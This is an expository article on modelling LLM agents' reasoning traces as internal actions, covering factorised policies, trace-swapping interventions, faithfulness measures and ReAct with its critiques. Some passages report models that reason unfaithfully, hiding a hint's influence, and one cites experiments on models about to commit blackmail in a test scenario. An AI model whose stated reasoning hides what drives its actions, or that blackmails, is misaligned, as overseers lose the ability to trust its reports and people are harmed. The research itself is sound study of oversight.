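# Treating reasoning tokens as internal actions in formal models of language model agents

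## Policies, histories and reasoning tokens

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step in a task, such as a command to a computer or a query to a search engine, and receives the result as text. Most such agents write some reasoning before each step. This reasoning becomes part of the model's input, so it can change what the agent does next. Many formal descriptions therefore treat it as a second kind of action. An *environment action* (a) is an output that something outside the model executes, such as a tool call, a command or a final answer. An *internal action* is an output that changes only the agent's own context and has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. The usual example is the *reasoning trace* (z), the text that a model writes before an environment action. Formal descriptions differ in what they assume about the link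 between the trace and the computation that selects the environment action, and this assumption is often not explicit in the notation.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) illustrates the problem with a small file system. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive without ever touching a locked one. The first message lists which files are locked. Background events later toggle the locks, and each announcement names the file but not whether it is now locked. Suppose that beta.log starts unlocked and one event toggles it. The file is now locked, but no line of the agent's input contains that fact. Before moving the file, the agent has to infer the lock's state from the earlier messages or issue a command to check it.

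### Decision processes

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. A *policy* gives the probability of each possible output in a given situation, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

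Agents rarely see the whole state. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment sends an observation (o) that reveals only part of the state. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text adventure in which the agent outputs "go south" and reads that it is standing in front of a garden, while the rest of the game world stays hidden. In the file system, the hidden state includes the true lock values, and the announcements are observations.

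One observation is seldom enough to act on, so the policy takes a *history* (h) as its input. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, define the history at step t as every observation so far, together with all earlier reasoning and actions:

hₜ = (o₁, z₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Real systems often keep less of the history. Mouseli and Moayedi used Qwen3 models, whose default chat format deletes earlier reasoning from the prompt, so h is best read as whatever the context contains just before the current trace begins. In their task, the recorded events and commands always determine the locks exactly, though the model may not use that record.

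### Tokens and turns

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, a neural network maps all the tokens so far to a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampler draws one, and the program appends it to the input. *LMRL Gym* (2023) points out that all the previous tokens together form a Markov state, though a single token does not. With that sequence as the state, each new token can count as one action.

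A *turn*, the model's complete reply before the environment responds, can also count as one action. *SeeUPO* (2026) describes both conventions. At the token level, the state is the query plus the tokens so far. At the sequence level, one time step covers a whole response, so a single-turn task becomes a contextual bandit, meaning one choice in a given context. *Stratagem* (2026) works with turns, where each action contains a reasoning trace and an executable part. The convention affects training because it determines which pieces of text receive credit for a reward, but it does not change a policy's value. *ArCHer* (2024) constructs a token-level process in which any token-by-token policy has the same value as in the utterance-level process.

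Neither convention distinguishes reasoning from commands. Treating each token as an action makes reasoning tokens and command tokens the same kind of action, and treating each turn as an action combines them into one. But the environment executes a command only once it is complete, which suggests splitting each turn into reasoning z followed by a command a. ReAct, an early agent method, made such a split by adding language to the set of actions.

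### What the chain rule assumes

Once the turn has two parts, the probability of the whole turn splits as well:

p(z, a | h) = p(z | h) · p(a | h, z)

A policy in this form is a *factorised policy*. Liu and colleagues label the first factor internal thought and the second external action, but the equation is an application of the chain rule of probability and doesn't describe how agents decide. Because p(a | h, z) is by definition p(z, a | h) divided by p(z | h), the equation holds for any joint distribution over z and a. The reverse factorisation, p(a | h) · p(z | h, a), puts the action first and holds equally well. Both hold even for someone who decides at once and then composes a justification. The z-first version is more practical for language models because it follows the order of writing, so both factors are products of probabilities that the network outputs.

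The equation does not imply that the action depends on the reasoning, although it is easy to infer this from the fact that the reasoning comes before the action, which anyone can confirm from a transcript. Dependence means that for some history h, two different traces z and z′ lead to different action probabilities, p(a | h, z) ≠ p(a | h, z′). The equation also does not imply *full mediation*, the stronger claim that the action depends only on the reasoning. Full mediation requires p(a | h, z) = p(a | h′, z) for every pair of histories, so that p(a | h, z) reduces to p(a | z).

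A diagram shows what full mediation rules out:

```
h ─────► z ─────► a
│                 ▲
└─────────────────┘
    direct path
```

The arrow along the bottom is the *direct path*, the influence of the history on the action that does not pass through the trace. Full mediation means there is no direct path, but an ordinary language model's architecture allows one, because the tokens of the command can depend on every earlier token, including those in the announcement of the toggle.

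The table below gives made-up probabilities that an agent moves beta.log, for three imaginary agents.

| Agent | File locked, trace concludes "locked" | File locked, trace concludes "unlocked" | File unlocked, trace concludes "locked" | File unlocked, trace concludes "unlocked" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action ignores the trace | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Action uses history and trace | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
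| Full mediation | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

If these agents always reason correctly, an observer sees only the outer two columns, where the three agents are identical, so no number of ordinary transcripts would distinguish them. The agents differ in the inner columns, which can be filled in only by pairing a history with the wrong trace. Mouseli and Moayedi did this by swapping traces between histories that differed in one lock value. When that value had not changed since the start, the decision to move the file followed the supplied trace in nearly every pair.

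An information-based definition has the same problem. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, call a trace complete when the conditional mutual information I(h; a | z) is close to zero, which means that an observer who knows z learns almost nothing more about a from h. Full mediation implies completeness, but the converse is false. In the outer columns, the trace already shows whether the file is locked, so the condition holds even for the agent that ignores its trace. Jia and colleagues therefore also require necessity, meaning that the answer depends causally on the trace, and they point out that transcripts alone cannot establish this.

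Within one model, the active arrows can vary by task. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) considered four graphs over instruction, reasoning and answer: a chain through the reasoning, a common cause in which the instruction drives both of the others, a full connection with every arrow present, and an isolated answer that neither of the others affects. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model. On addition of long numbers, corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 76.4%, while a misleading suggestion in the instruction, with the reasoning unchanged, cut it to 22.8%. On grade-school word problems, corrupting the reasoning cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%, while the misleading suggestion had no effect. Bao and colleagues classify the word problems as a chain, but they kept the question constant and varied only the rest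 of the instruction. The question is part of h and may still have affected the answer directly, so their result does not establish full mediation.

### Replacing the text

In an *intervention*, an experimenter replaces the reasoning, or an activation inside the network, with another value and observes whether the action changes. The notation do(z) marks a trace that the experimenter put in place rather than one the model wrote. The two cases generally require different predictions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model that learns from the expert's record, without seeing where the prize was, will associate every choice with winning. If it then picks a box at random and treats its own pick as evidence of where the prize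 is, it predicts a prize with certainty, when the true chance is one half. The error arises because the prize's location is a common cause of the expert's choice and the outcome. If the model can see the location, conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same prediction.

In the three-node diagram the common cause of z and a is h, and h is visible. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, supply the remaining piece. They describe a language model as stateless, and they write each token as a function of the text before it and a noise term that the sampler draws independently at that step. Let u₁ be all the noise behind the reasoning tokens and u₂ all the noise behind the action tokens. Then

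z = f(h, u₁) and a = g(h, z, u₂).

If an experimenter overwrites the trace with z′, the action becomes g(h, z′, u₂). Now consider instead the runs in which the model writes z′ unprompted. Those runs are a selected group, because u₁ must have taken values that lead to z′. But u₂ is independent of u₁, so the selection leaves its distribution alone, and the action in those runs is also g(h, z′, u₂) with the same noise. Therefore

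p(a | do(z), h) = p(a | h, z).

An experimenter can substitute a different trace while keeping the history fixed, and measure the text's effect as the difference in action probabilities, without any statistical correction.

The result depends on three conditions. First, the activations that select the action must be computable from the visible tokens. Deployed systems store activations between tokens to save time, which is harmless as long as the software recomputes them after the edit. But if an agent carried a hidden vector forward alongside its text, the computation of z could affect a through that vector, which the edit does not change. Second, the sampling noise must be independent from token to token, because a single random draw that influenced both the trace and the command would be a hidden common cause. Third, h must be the whole history. If someone pools many histories and compares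 traces that conclude "locked" with traces that conclude "unlocked", they will find a strong association with the agent's moves even when the agent ignores its traces, because the history produces both the traces and the moves.

The equation gives the correct action probabilities for whatever text the experimenter inserts, whether or not the model would write anything like it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They inserted sentences expressing things such as doubt or ethical considerations into the reasoning of models that were about to commit blackmail in a test scenario. The effects clustered near zero when the sentences were handwritten or taken from other models or contexts. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself produced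 on resampling had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail altogether. Macar and colleagues attribute the difference to the unfamiliarity of the off-policy text and to the model's tendency to correct errors as it continues writing.

A null result from a handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that reasoning has no effect on what the model does. It is better to swap in a complete trace that the same model wrote for a nearly identical history, as in the file-system test. That trace is fluent and in the model's own style, but the design is still imperfect because the trace misdescribes the history that now precedes it.

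### Faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects the process that selected the action. The definition is graded because Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that explanations may never satisfy an all-or-nothing definition.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a faithful trace as a correct causal abstraction of the computation. Such a trace keeps the factors that mattered and the causal relations between them, but need not report every internal operation. They give four conditions for faithfulness. Each step should be causally relevant, so that negating it would change the conclusion. The conclusion should depend causally on the reasoning and not on some unmentioned factor. The trace should include every critical cause. It should also be sound by the normal standards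 of good reasoning. They hedge on this last condition because a model may reason badly and report it accurately, but this is hard to reconcile with their description of all four conditions as jointly necessary.

Faithfulness is different from both usefulness and causal influence. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves decisions, from faithful reasoning, and a trace can be functional without being faithful.

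Full mediation also does not settle whether a trace gives the real reasons for an action. An agent might write "archive the unlocked file" in its trace and then copy the file's exact name from the history. This direct path from the history to the command is harmless because the trace still gives the real reason for the command. A trace can also carry an influence that it never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and for 40 questions they selected a trace that reached the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted growing portions of each trace after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations at each point. The share of hinted answers generally rose as the pasted portion grew, usually gradually rather than at any one sentence. The hint had acted through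 the text by affecting which facts came up and how often the model doubled back (the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in hinted traces). *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) likewise reports that unmentioned hints still have a measurable indirect effect, meaning an effect that runs through the trace. Reading such a trace would not reveal the hint, even though replacing the trace would change the answer.

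## ReAct: adding language to the action space

ReAct, whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting", is a method of prompting a language model to write thoughts between its commands. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, started from an ordinary agent whose policy π(a | h) picks from a set of actions A. They then enlarged the set:

Â = A ∪ L

L is the space of language, so any text the model can write is also an action. An action from L is a thought, ReAct's name for a reasoning trace. It is an internal action that brings no observation back and only extends the history:

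after a thought: hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, zₜ)

after a command: hₜ₊₁ = (hₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁)

Yao and colleagues added thoughts because working out the right command from the history may take a lot of computation. A thought records an intermediate result, such as the next subgoal, that the model can read at the next step.

Each thought takes its own step, and a single policy decides whether the next output is a thought or a command. The agent may write several thoughts in a row or go a long time without one. Later two-part policies instead have one factor for the reasoning and another for the action.

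Commands and thoughts are both text, so the wording alone does not show which set an output belongs to. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the ReAct agent marks each thought with the prefix "think:". The reply to a thought is always "OK.", so it carries no information about the household.

The language space L is unlimited, so it is hard for an agent to learn to use it from scratch. Yao and colleagues therefore prompted PaLM-540B, a large pretrained Google model, with a few human-written example episodes and left its parameters unchanged.

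### One household episode

In one ALFWorld game, the task was to put a clean knife on a countertop. The ReAct agent solved it in 21 outputs, five of them internal.

| Step | Output | Kind | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plan: find and take a knife, clean it at the sink, put it on a countertop | Internal | "OK." |
| 2 | List of likely places, starting with cabinet 1 | Internal | "OK." |
| 3–12 | Go to cabinets 1–6, drawers 1–3 and countertop 1 | Environment | Six are closed, four show no knife |
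| 13 | Go to countertop 2 | Environment | A knife is among the objects |
| 14 | Knife found, so take it next | Internal | "OK." |
| 15 | Take the knife | Environment | The agent holds the knife |
| 16 | Knife taken, so go to the sink and clean it next | Internal | "OK." |
| 17–18 | Go to the sink, clean the knife | Environment | The knife is clean |
| 19 | Knife cleaned, so put it on countertop 1 next | Internal | "OK." |
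| 20–21 | Go to countertop 1, put the knife down | Environment | The knife is on the countertop |

The agent searched in the order of the list in step 2, which differs from the order in the game's description of the room. It never opened any of the closed cabinets or drawers.

Yao and colleagues ran the same game with a baseline called Act, whose prompt had no thoughts. This agent found the knife faster, on its second command. It then tried to clean the knife without going to the sink, got the reply "Nothing happens", and repeated the same few commands until the run ended. In a third run, the prompt allowed only a narrow kind of thought. That agent wrote that it needed to "find a clean knife". It then put the unwashed knife on the countertop and kept trying to put it there again. Its commands followed a mistaken thought, which is consistent with the commands depending on the thought, but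 the three runs can't establish this because they used different prompts.

### The original results

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on four benchmarks. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER asks whether a claim is supported, refuted, or impossible to decide from the evidence. On both, the agent could search Wikipedia, look up a string on a page, or finish with an answer, and it wrote a thought before each command. In ALFWorld (134 unseen games) and WebShop (500 shopping instructions on a simulated site), the model chose when to write a thought. The Act prompts used the same example episodes with the thoughts removed.

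| Method (PaLM-540B unless trained) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) | ALFWorld, success (%) | WebShop, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Majority vote over 21 reasoning samples | 33.4 | 60.4 | – | – |
| Act | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Better combination of ReAct and voting | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |
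| Best trained system cited | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of six prompts. ReAct's average over the six was 57%, and even its worst prompt, at 48%, did better than the best Act prompt. The gain over Act was large in the two interactive tasks but only about two points in the two Wikipedia tasks. On HotpotQA, reasoning without any search did slightly better than ReAct.

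ReAct's results varied with the model. In the published code, *ReAct Prompting*, the GPT-3 agent scored higher than the PaLM agent on ALFWorld (78.4%) but lower on FEVER and WebShop. With the smaller 8- and 62-billion-parameter PaLM models, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA, but it became the best after fine-tuning on 3,000 successful episodes.

Yao and colleagues also labelled 200 HotpotQA transcripts by hand, half from ReAct and half from reasoning alone. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of the failures with ReAct. ReAct made more reasoning errors, often by repeating earlier thoughts and commands. These errors caused 47% of its failures, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. Among correct answers, 6% with ReAct and 14% with reasoning alone rested on invented facts or reasoning.

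### What the gain over Act leaves open

The comparison with Act shows that one prompt works better than another. It is weaker evidence that commands depend on thoughts, because removing the thoughts changes several things at once. The examples no longer explain how to divide a task into subgoals, and those examples are part of h. The model also writes fewer tokens before each command, and so does less computation. A test of dependence would keep h fixed and vary only z. (The removal was also incomplete, since the Act prompt that Yao and colleagues print for the cleaning task still contains one thought.)

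A second comparison tests the content of the thoughts more directly. The narrow thoughts in the third knife run imitate Inner Monologue, an earlier robotics method. They were limited to the current goal and subgoal, with no reasoning about when a subgoal was complete or where an object was likely to be. The best prompt with these thoughts reached 53% on ALFWorld, against 71% for ReAct. This suggests that content matters, though the narrow thoughts were also much more frequent, and they did better than ReAct's on the cleaning tasks (68% against 58%).

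The most direct evidence that the agent's commands depend on its thoughts comes from a single intervention in a failing ALFWorld episode. A person deleted a hallucinated sentence from one thought and added hints to a later one, which changed the agent's commands and led it to complete the task. But the hints gave the agent new information, and one episode cannot show how often the agent's own thoughts change its commands.

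Two of the printed transcripts show an agent acting against its own conclusion. In WebShop, a shopper asked for a sixteen-pack of banana chips. In its thought, the agent repeated the request but called the pack of 6 a good buy, then correctly selected the pack of 16. This choice matches the instruction and the product page, which suggests a direct path from the history to the action, although the word "sixteen" in the thought could also have produced it. The other case comes from the reasoning-only baseline, which had to say whether Vanderbilt or Emory University was founded first. In its trace, the model dated Vanderbilt to 1873 and Emory to 1836 and concluded that Vanderbilt was first, but it answered Emory. The answer fits the dates but not the conclusion, so the model may have used the trace without following its stated logic.

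### The brittle-foundations critique

In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) tested whether ReAct's performance comes from its thoughts. They rewrote only the example episodes in the ALFWorld prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct played all 134 games, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus played 60 to save money.

Some of the rewrites changed where the thoughts appeared or what they contained. One put all the thoughts at the start of each example. Another replaced them with placebo text, a stock prompting phrase with no information about the task. A third added two invalid commands and the reply "Nothing happens" to the examples, so they showed mistakes but not what to do next. Other rewrites made the examples less similar to the task by replacing object names with synonyms or taking one or both examples from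 a different type of task.

| Success rate (%) | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude-Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct examples | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| Placebo text | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Invalid commands | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms in the examples | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| One example from another task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
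| Both examples from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues attributed ReAct's performance to the similarity between the examples and the task, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with commands or the content of the thoughts. They described the model as retrieving an approximate match from its prompt. The last row is their strongest evidence, since every model nearly always failed there even though the different tasks share most of their commands. In another test, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two.

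There is fairly good evidence that interleaving thoughts with actions is not essential. All three GPT models did better with the thoughts at the start, and Claude-Opus did only slightly worse. But a plan at the start of an episode remains in the history, so later commands can still depend on it.

The claim about content is less secure. With placebo text, Claude-Opus, which had the highest score with the original examples, fell from 34 of 60 games to 18. If the games are independent, that drop is about three standard errors. GPT-4's rise from 14 to 22 games is under two and could be noise. The baselines are also low compared with other ReAct results on ALFWorld. GPT-4 solved 23.3% of its games, while the older GPT-3 had solved 78.4%, and GPT-4o later averaged 79.4% on the same 134 games when Dongre, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested ReAct for *ReSpAct*. Differences this large support the charge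 of brittleness, but they may also mean that another problem, such as the command format, limited the agents and hid any effect of the thoughts. Dongre and colleagues did not vary the content of the thoughts, so their higher score does not show whether content matters.

A more basic limit is that Verma and colleagues changed the examples, which belong to h, and then let each model write its own thoughts. A model could rely on similar examples and still issue commands that depend on its thoughts. If it sees examples from the wrong task, it might write thoughts suited to that task and then follow them, which would produce the failures in the last row. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to replace the thought itself, as later experiments in file-system and household tasks do.

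Verma and colleagues briefly examined the commands that agents issued right after their own thoughts. These commands were invalid 40% of the time for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 80% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The researchers interpreted this as a failure to act on the thoughts. But an agent can also issue an invalid command by following a bad thought exactly, and they gave no error rate for commands not preceded by a thought.

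### Agreement between thoughts and commands

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) directly checked whether commands agree with the thoughts before them. They sampled 40 episodes from each of three software-repair agents, RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands. About ten episodes per agent were successful. The 120 episodes contain 2,822 steps, each with a thought, an action and its result.

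The researchers used open coding, starting without fixed labels and developing them as they read. They labelled about 14,000 pairs of five types: thought to action, thought to next thought, action to next action, result to next thought, and result to next action. A thought and an action are aligned if the action follows logically from the thought, as when a thought about inspecting a function's uses leads to a search for calls to that function. Some of the researchers labelled every pair and discussed unclear cases with the others.

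Bouzenia and Pradel found that mismatches between an agent's thoughts and actions were rare but strongly correlated with failure or higher cost. They recommend that agents explicitly check for these mismatches. Such a check might not help if something else, such as a hard bug, causes both the mismatch and the failure.

The high rate of agreement doesn't show that the thoughts determined the actions, since an agent that ignores its thoughts can also be scored as aligned. For AutoCodeRover, the researchers' software had to treat whatever text came before a tool call as a thought, so some of what it labeled as thoughts may be ordinary commentary.

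### Where internal actions end

Whether text counts as an action or a thought also depends on how a study defines its categories. One of the software study's eight types of action is "explain", which covers natural-language summaries of a bug or a fix. Under ReAct's definition, the same text would be a thought if nothing outside the model received it.

Dongre and colleagues made this boundary explicit by adding speech to ReAct. Their agent has a set of dialogue actions U, a subset of L. A thought still gets the reply "OK.", but an utterance from U goes to the user, whose answer enters the history as an observation. In one ALFWorld episode, the agent wrote a thought listing the likely places for a tomato. It then gave the user nearly the same list and asked where to look, and the user said there was one in the garbage can. Only the question to the user had an effect outside the agent, so it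 was an environment action even though it was plain language.

With GPT-4o, adding speech raised average success on ALFWorld from 79.4% to 85.3%. A simulated user with full knowledge of the game supplied the answers, so part of the gain came from extra information. Dongre and colleagues also gave the ordinary ReAct agent hints about where objects were, and these alone raised its success to 83.6%, most of the same gain. On 100 WebShop instructions, the smaller GPT-4o-mini's success rose from 8% to 12% with a simulated user and to 50% with a human.

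Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language*, went further and treated language as one environment among several. The state is (h, e, x), where e is the active environment and x is the hidden state of the external environments. The policy is π(a | h, e). The agent starts in the language environment, where each action adds a token to h. It can also choose a routing action that opens another environment, such as a calculator, and it can then choose only that environment's actions. In the calculator, these are key presses, and pressing "=" returns the result and switches back to the language environment. A reasoning token and a key press are therefore both actions, and they differ only in which environment is active.

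ReAct's thoughts neither affect the environment nor return an observation. Calculator calls and ReAct's Wikipedia searches also change nothing outside the agent's context, but they do return a result. A calculation is therefore an environment action if we classify outputs by where they are executed, but an internal action if we classify them by what they change. In Yue and colleagues' sorting task, the agent compares and swaps pairs of numbers to sort a list it cannot see. A comparison only adds information to h, whereas a swap changes x.

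The choice of action space can affect learning. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining four given numbers to reach a target. With the same training method, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 84.25% of the puzzles using the separate calculator actions and 55.15% when it had to write its calculator calls as ordinary text. As an intervention, the training method forces the agent to open the calculator partway through an attempt, usually at a point where the model already gave the word "calculate" a high probability, and compares the reward with that of the original attempt. The comparison measures the value of using the calculator at that point, but not whether the keys the agent presses depend on the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

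## A policy split into a reasoning part and an action part

Many models since ReAct give every step both a thought and a command, and write the policy as two factors. In their survey of agentic reasoning, Liu and colleagues use

π(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) · π_exec(a | h, z)

where π_reason produces the reasoning trace and π_exec the environment action. By the chain rule, this holds for any agent that writes a trace, but Liu and colleagues also read it as a description of how agents work, in which the agent computes in the space of traces before it commits to an action.

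### The survey's full model

The policy belongs to a POMDP with nine components, ⟨X, O, A, Z, M, T, Ω, R, γ⟩. Seven are standard, and the survey adds Z and M to describe the agent itself. The examples below come from the file-system task.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X | Environment states, which the agent cannot see | The true lock values |
| O | Observations | An announcement that names beta.log |
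| A | Environment actions | Moving beta.log |
| Z | Reasoning traces | "beta.log is now locked" |
| M | Memory states that summarise the history | A list of current locks |
| T | Probability of each next state | A move changes a file's location |
| Ω | Probability of each observation in a given state | A toggle produces an announcement |
| R | Reward | A point for a correct archive |
| γ | Discount factor | – |

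Liu and colleagues replace the history h with a memory state m. The two are equivalent only if m keeps everything in h that affects the trace and the action. A summary that left out one toggle would not be equivalent to h.

The survey uses the factorised policy for both training and search. Training changes the model's parameters to raise the expected reward. In search, the parameters stay fixed while software generates several candidate traces, scores each with a heuristic value v(h, z), and continues from the best one. Search can improve the action only if π_exec depends on z, because otherwise the choice of trace doesn't change the action probabilities.

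### Hidden plans and written traces

Liu and colleagues describe the members of Z as "latent plans, optionally verbalized as chain-of-thought". This description covers two different variables, a written trace, which is a string of tokens in the context, and a hidden plan k, which is a pattern in the network's activations.

The sampler draws the tokens of a reasoning trace, so π_reason can spread probability over many traces for the same history h. But an ordinary language model has no randomness before the sampler draws a token, so any plan it forms on reading h is a fixed function of h. π_reason then gives probability 1 to a single plan, and the two-part policy reduces to π(a | h).

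The two variables can also favour different actions. Suppose an agent's activations favour going left as soon as it has read the history. The agent then writes an argument for going right, but goes left. The equation holds whether the reasoning variable is k or the text, but the action follows the reasoning only if the variable is k.

Most of the survey's uses of z require it to be text. The survey includes earlier traces in the history, and a search needs candidates that an evaluator can read and compare. Anyone can also replace a written trace by editing the context, but they would have to find a hidden plan in the activations before replacing it. From here on, z is text unless stated otherwise.

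### Whether the split guarantees an informed action

*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim for the same factorisation. Auton, from Snap, the company behind Snapchat, combines a format for specifying business agents with software that runs them. Its formal model resembles the survey's and includes an explicit rule that reasoning leaves the environment's state unchanged. However, its reward can include a penalty for long or repetitive reasoning. The reasoning trace z then directly affects the reward, so it isn't strictly an internal action.

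An Auton agent first samples a reasoning trace z from π_reason(z | m; θ) and then an action a from π_action(a | m, z; φ), where θ and φ are the parameters of the two policies. Cao and colleagues argue that no action can occur without prior deliberation. They add that the trace informs the action "by construction" and that this makes impulsive actions less common. The software always obtains a trace before requesting an action, but this order does not make the action depend on the trace.

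Two imaginary agents at a fork in a path show why. Each writes "left" or "right" with probability 0.5. The first agent then has a 90% chance of going the way it wrote, and the second picks a direction at random.

| Thought | Action | Agent that follows its thought | Agent that acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Left | Right | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Right | Left | 0.05 | 0.25 |
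| Right | Right | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Both agents think before they act, and both fit the factorised policy with the same first factor. They differ only in the second factor, π_action. The second agent's π_action assigns the same probabilities whatever the trace contains, which Auton's definition allows. Both agents go left half the time, so they get the same average score under any reward that depends only on the direction.

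Cao and colleagues also apply the phrase "by construction" to their safety mechanism, where it is more accurate. While the model is writing an action, the software sets the probability of any token that would complete a forbidden action to zero. If the software recognises every forbidden action, none can occur, whatever the trace contains. A similar guarantee for reasoning would have to rule out policies that ignore z. Hiding the history from the action policy would impose full mediation, but it would still permit the agent that acts at random. Cao and colleagues report no experiments on whether the split reduces impulsive actions.

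### Two measures of dependence

Information theory gives a way to measure the difference between the two agents. The entropy H(a) is the uncertainty about the action in bits, and it equals 1 bit for a fair choice between left and right. The conditional mutual information

I(z; a | h) = H(a | h) − H(a | h, z)

is the average amount by which reading the trace reduces this uncertainty for someone who already knows the history. For the first agent, a reader who has seen the thought faces a 90/10 split, which has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. The thought therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the action. For the second agent it carries 0 bits.

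A second quantity concerns what bypasses the trace:

I(h; a | z) = H(a | z) − H(a | h, z)

Jia and colleagues call a trace complete when this quantity is close to zero. They note that a trace can meet this condition in a degenerate way when the output is uninformative, as it is for the agent that acts at random.

To compare the two measures, suppose the history now contains an instruction to go left or right, each equally often. As before, "follows" means "follows 90% of the time."

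| How the agent thinks | How the agent acts | Trace's information given the history (bits) | History's information given the trace (bits) | Does reversing the thought change the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Follows the thought | 0.53 | 0 | Yes |
| At random | At random | 0 | 0 | No |
| At random | Follows the instruction | 0 | 0.53 | No |
| Copies the instruction | Follows the thought | 0 | 0 | Yes |
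| Copies the instruction | Follows the instruction | 0 | 0 | No |

If h is the whole context and the sampling noise is independent, a positive I(z; a | h) means that the text affects the action, and a positive I(h; a | z) means that the direct path is active. A value of zero can have several causes. In the last two rows, the thought repeats the instruction, so once either is known the other adds no information, and both measures are zero whichever one the agent uses. *Potential Conditional Mutual Information* (2017) describes this problem for causal graphs in general, where the measured strength of an arrow vanishes when the variable held fixed nearly equals the cause. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) concludes that neither mutual information nor conditional mutual information is a suitable measure of causal strength in general. A capable agent whose traces restate the relevant facts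 is close to the last two rows, and only an intervention can show whether it acts on the trace or directly on the context.

The size of I(z; a | h) also depends on how much the thoughts vary. If the first agent still follows its thought 90% of the time but now writes "left" 99% of the time, the information drops from 0.53 to about 0.02 bits, although the agent uses its thought exactly as before. *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity* (2016) proposes two remedies. One calculates the information as if every thought were equally likely, and the other takes the largest value that any distribution of thoughts could give. Both give 0.53 bits here. Both remedies are harder to apply to real traces, because most possible token strings are gibberish and a model may respond differently to unfamiliar text than to its own.

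Even a large value of I(z; a | h) leaves open which part of the text matters. An agent that went left whenever its trace had an even number of words would score well. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, address this by splitting the trace in two. The support s is a minimal set of steps from which, with the question, one could derive the answer, and r is the rest of the trace. In the notation used here,

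I(z; a | h) = I(s; a | h) + I(r; a | h, s)

The first term measures how much the answer depends on steps that justify it, and the second measures how much it depends on other text, which they count as unfaithful. On mathematics and multi-step question answering, a higher unfaithful share was associated with greater uncertainty about the answer but had no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct. Both terms are conditional on the question, so an answer the model takes straight from the question adds nothing to either. A model could therefore ignore its reasoning completely and, by this measure, have no unfaithful information in its answer.

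Both measures are also hard to estimate for a language model. Computing I(z; a | h) exactly requires p(a | h), the model's action probabilities averaged over every trace it might write. As a shortcut, Jia and colleagues stop the answer tokens from drawing on the trace and measure how much the answer probabilities change. But answering with its own reasoning hidden is an unusual situation for the model, and the resulting probabilities need not match p(a | h).

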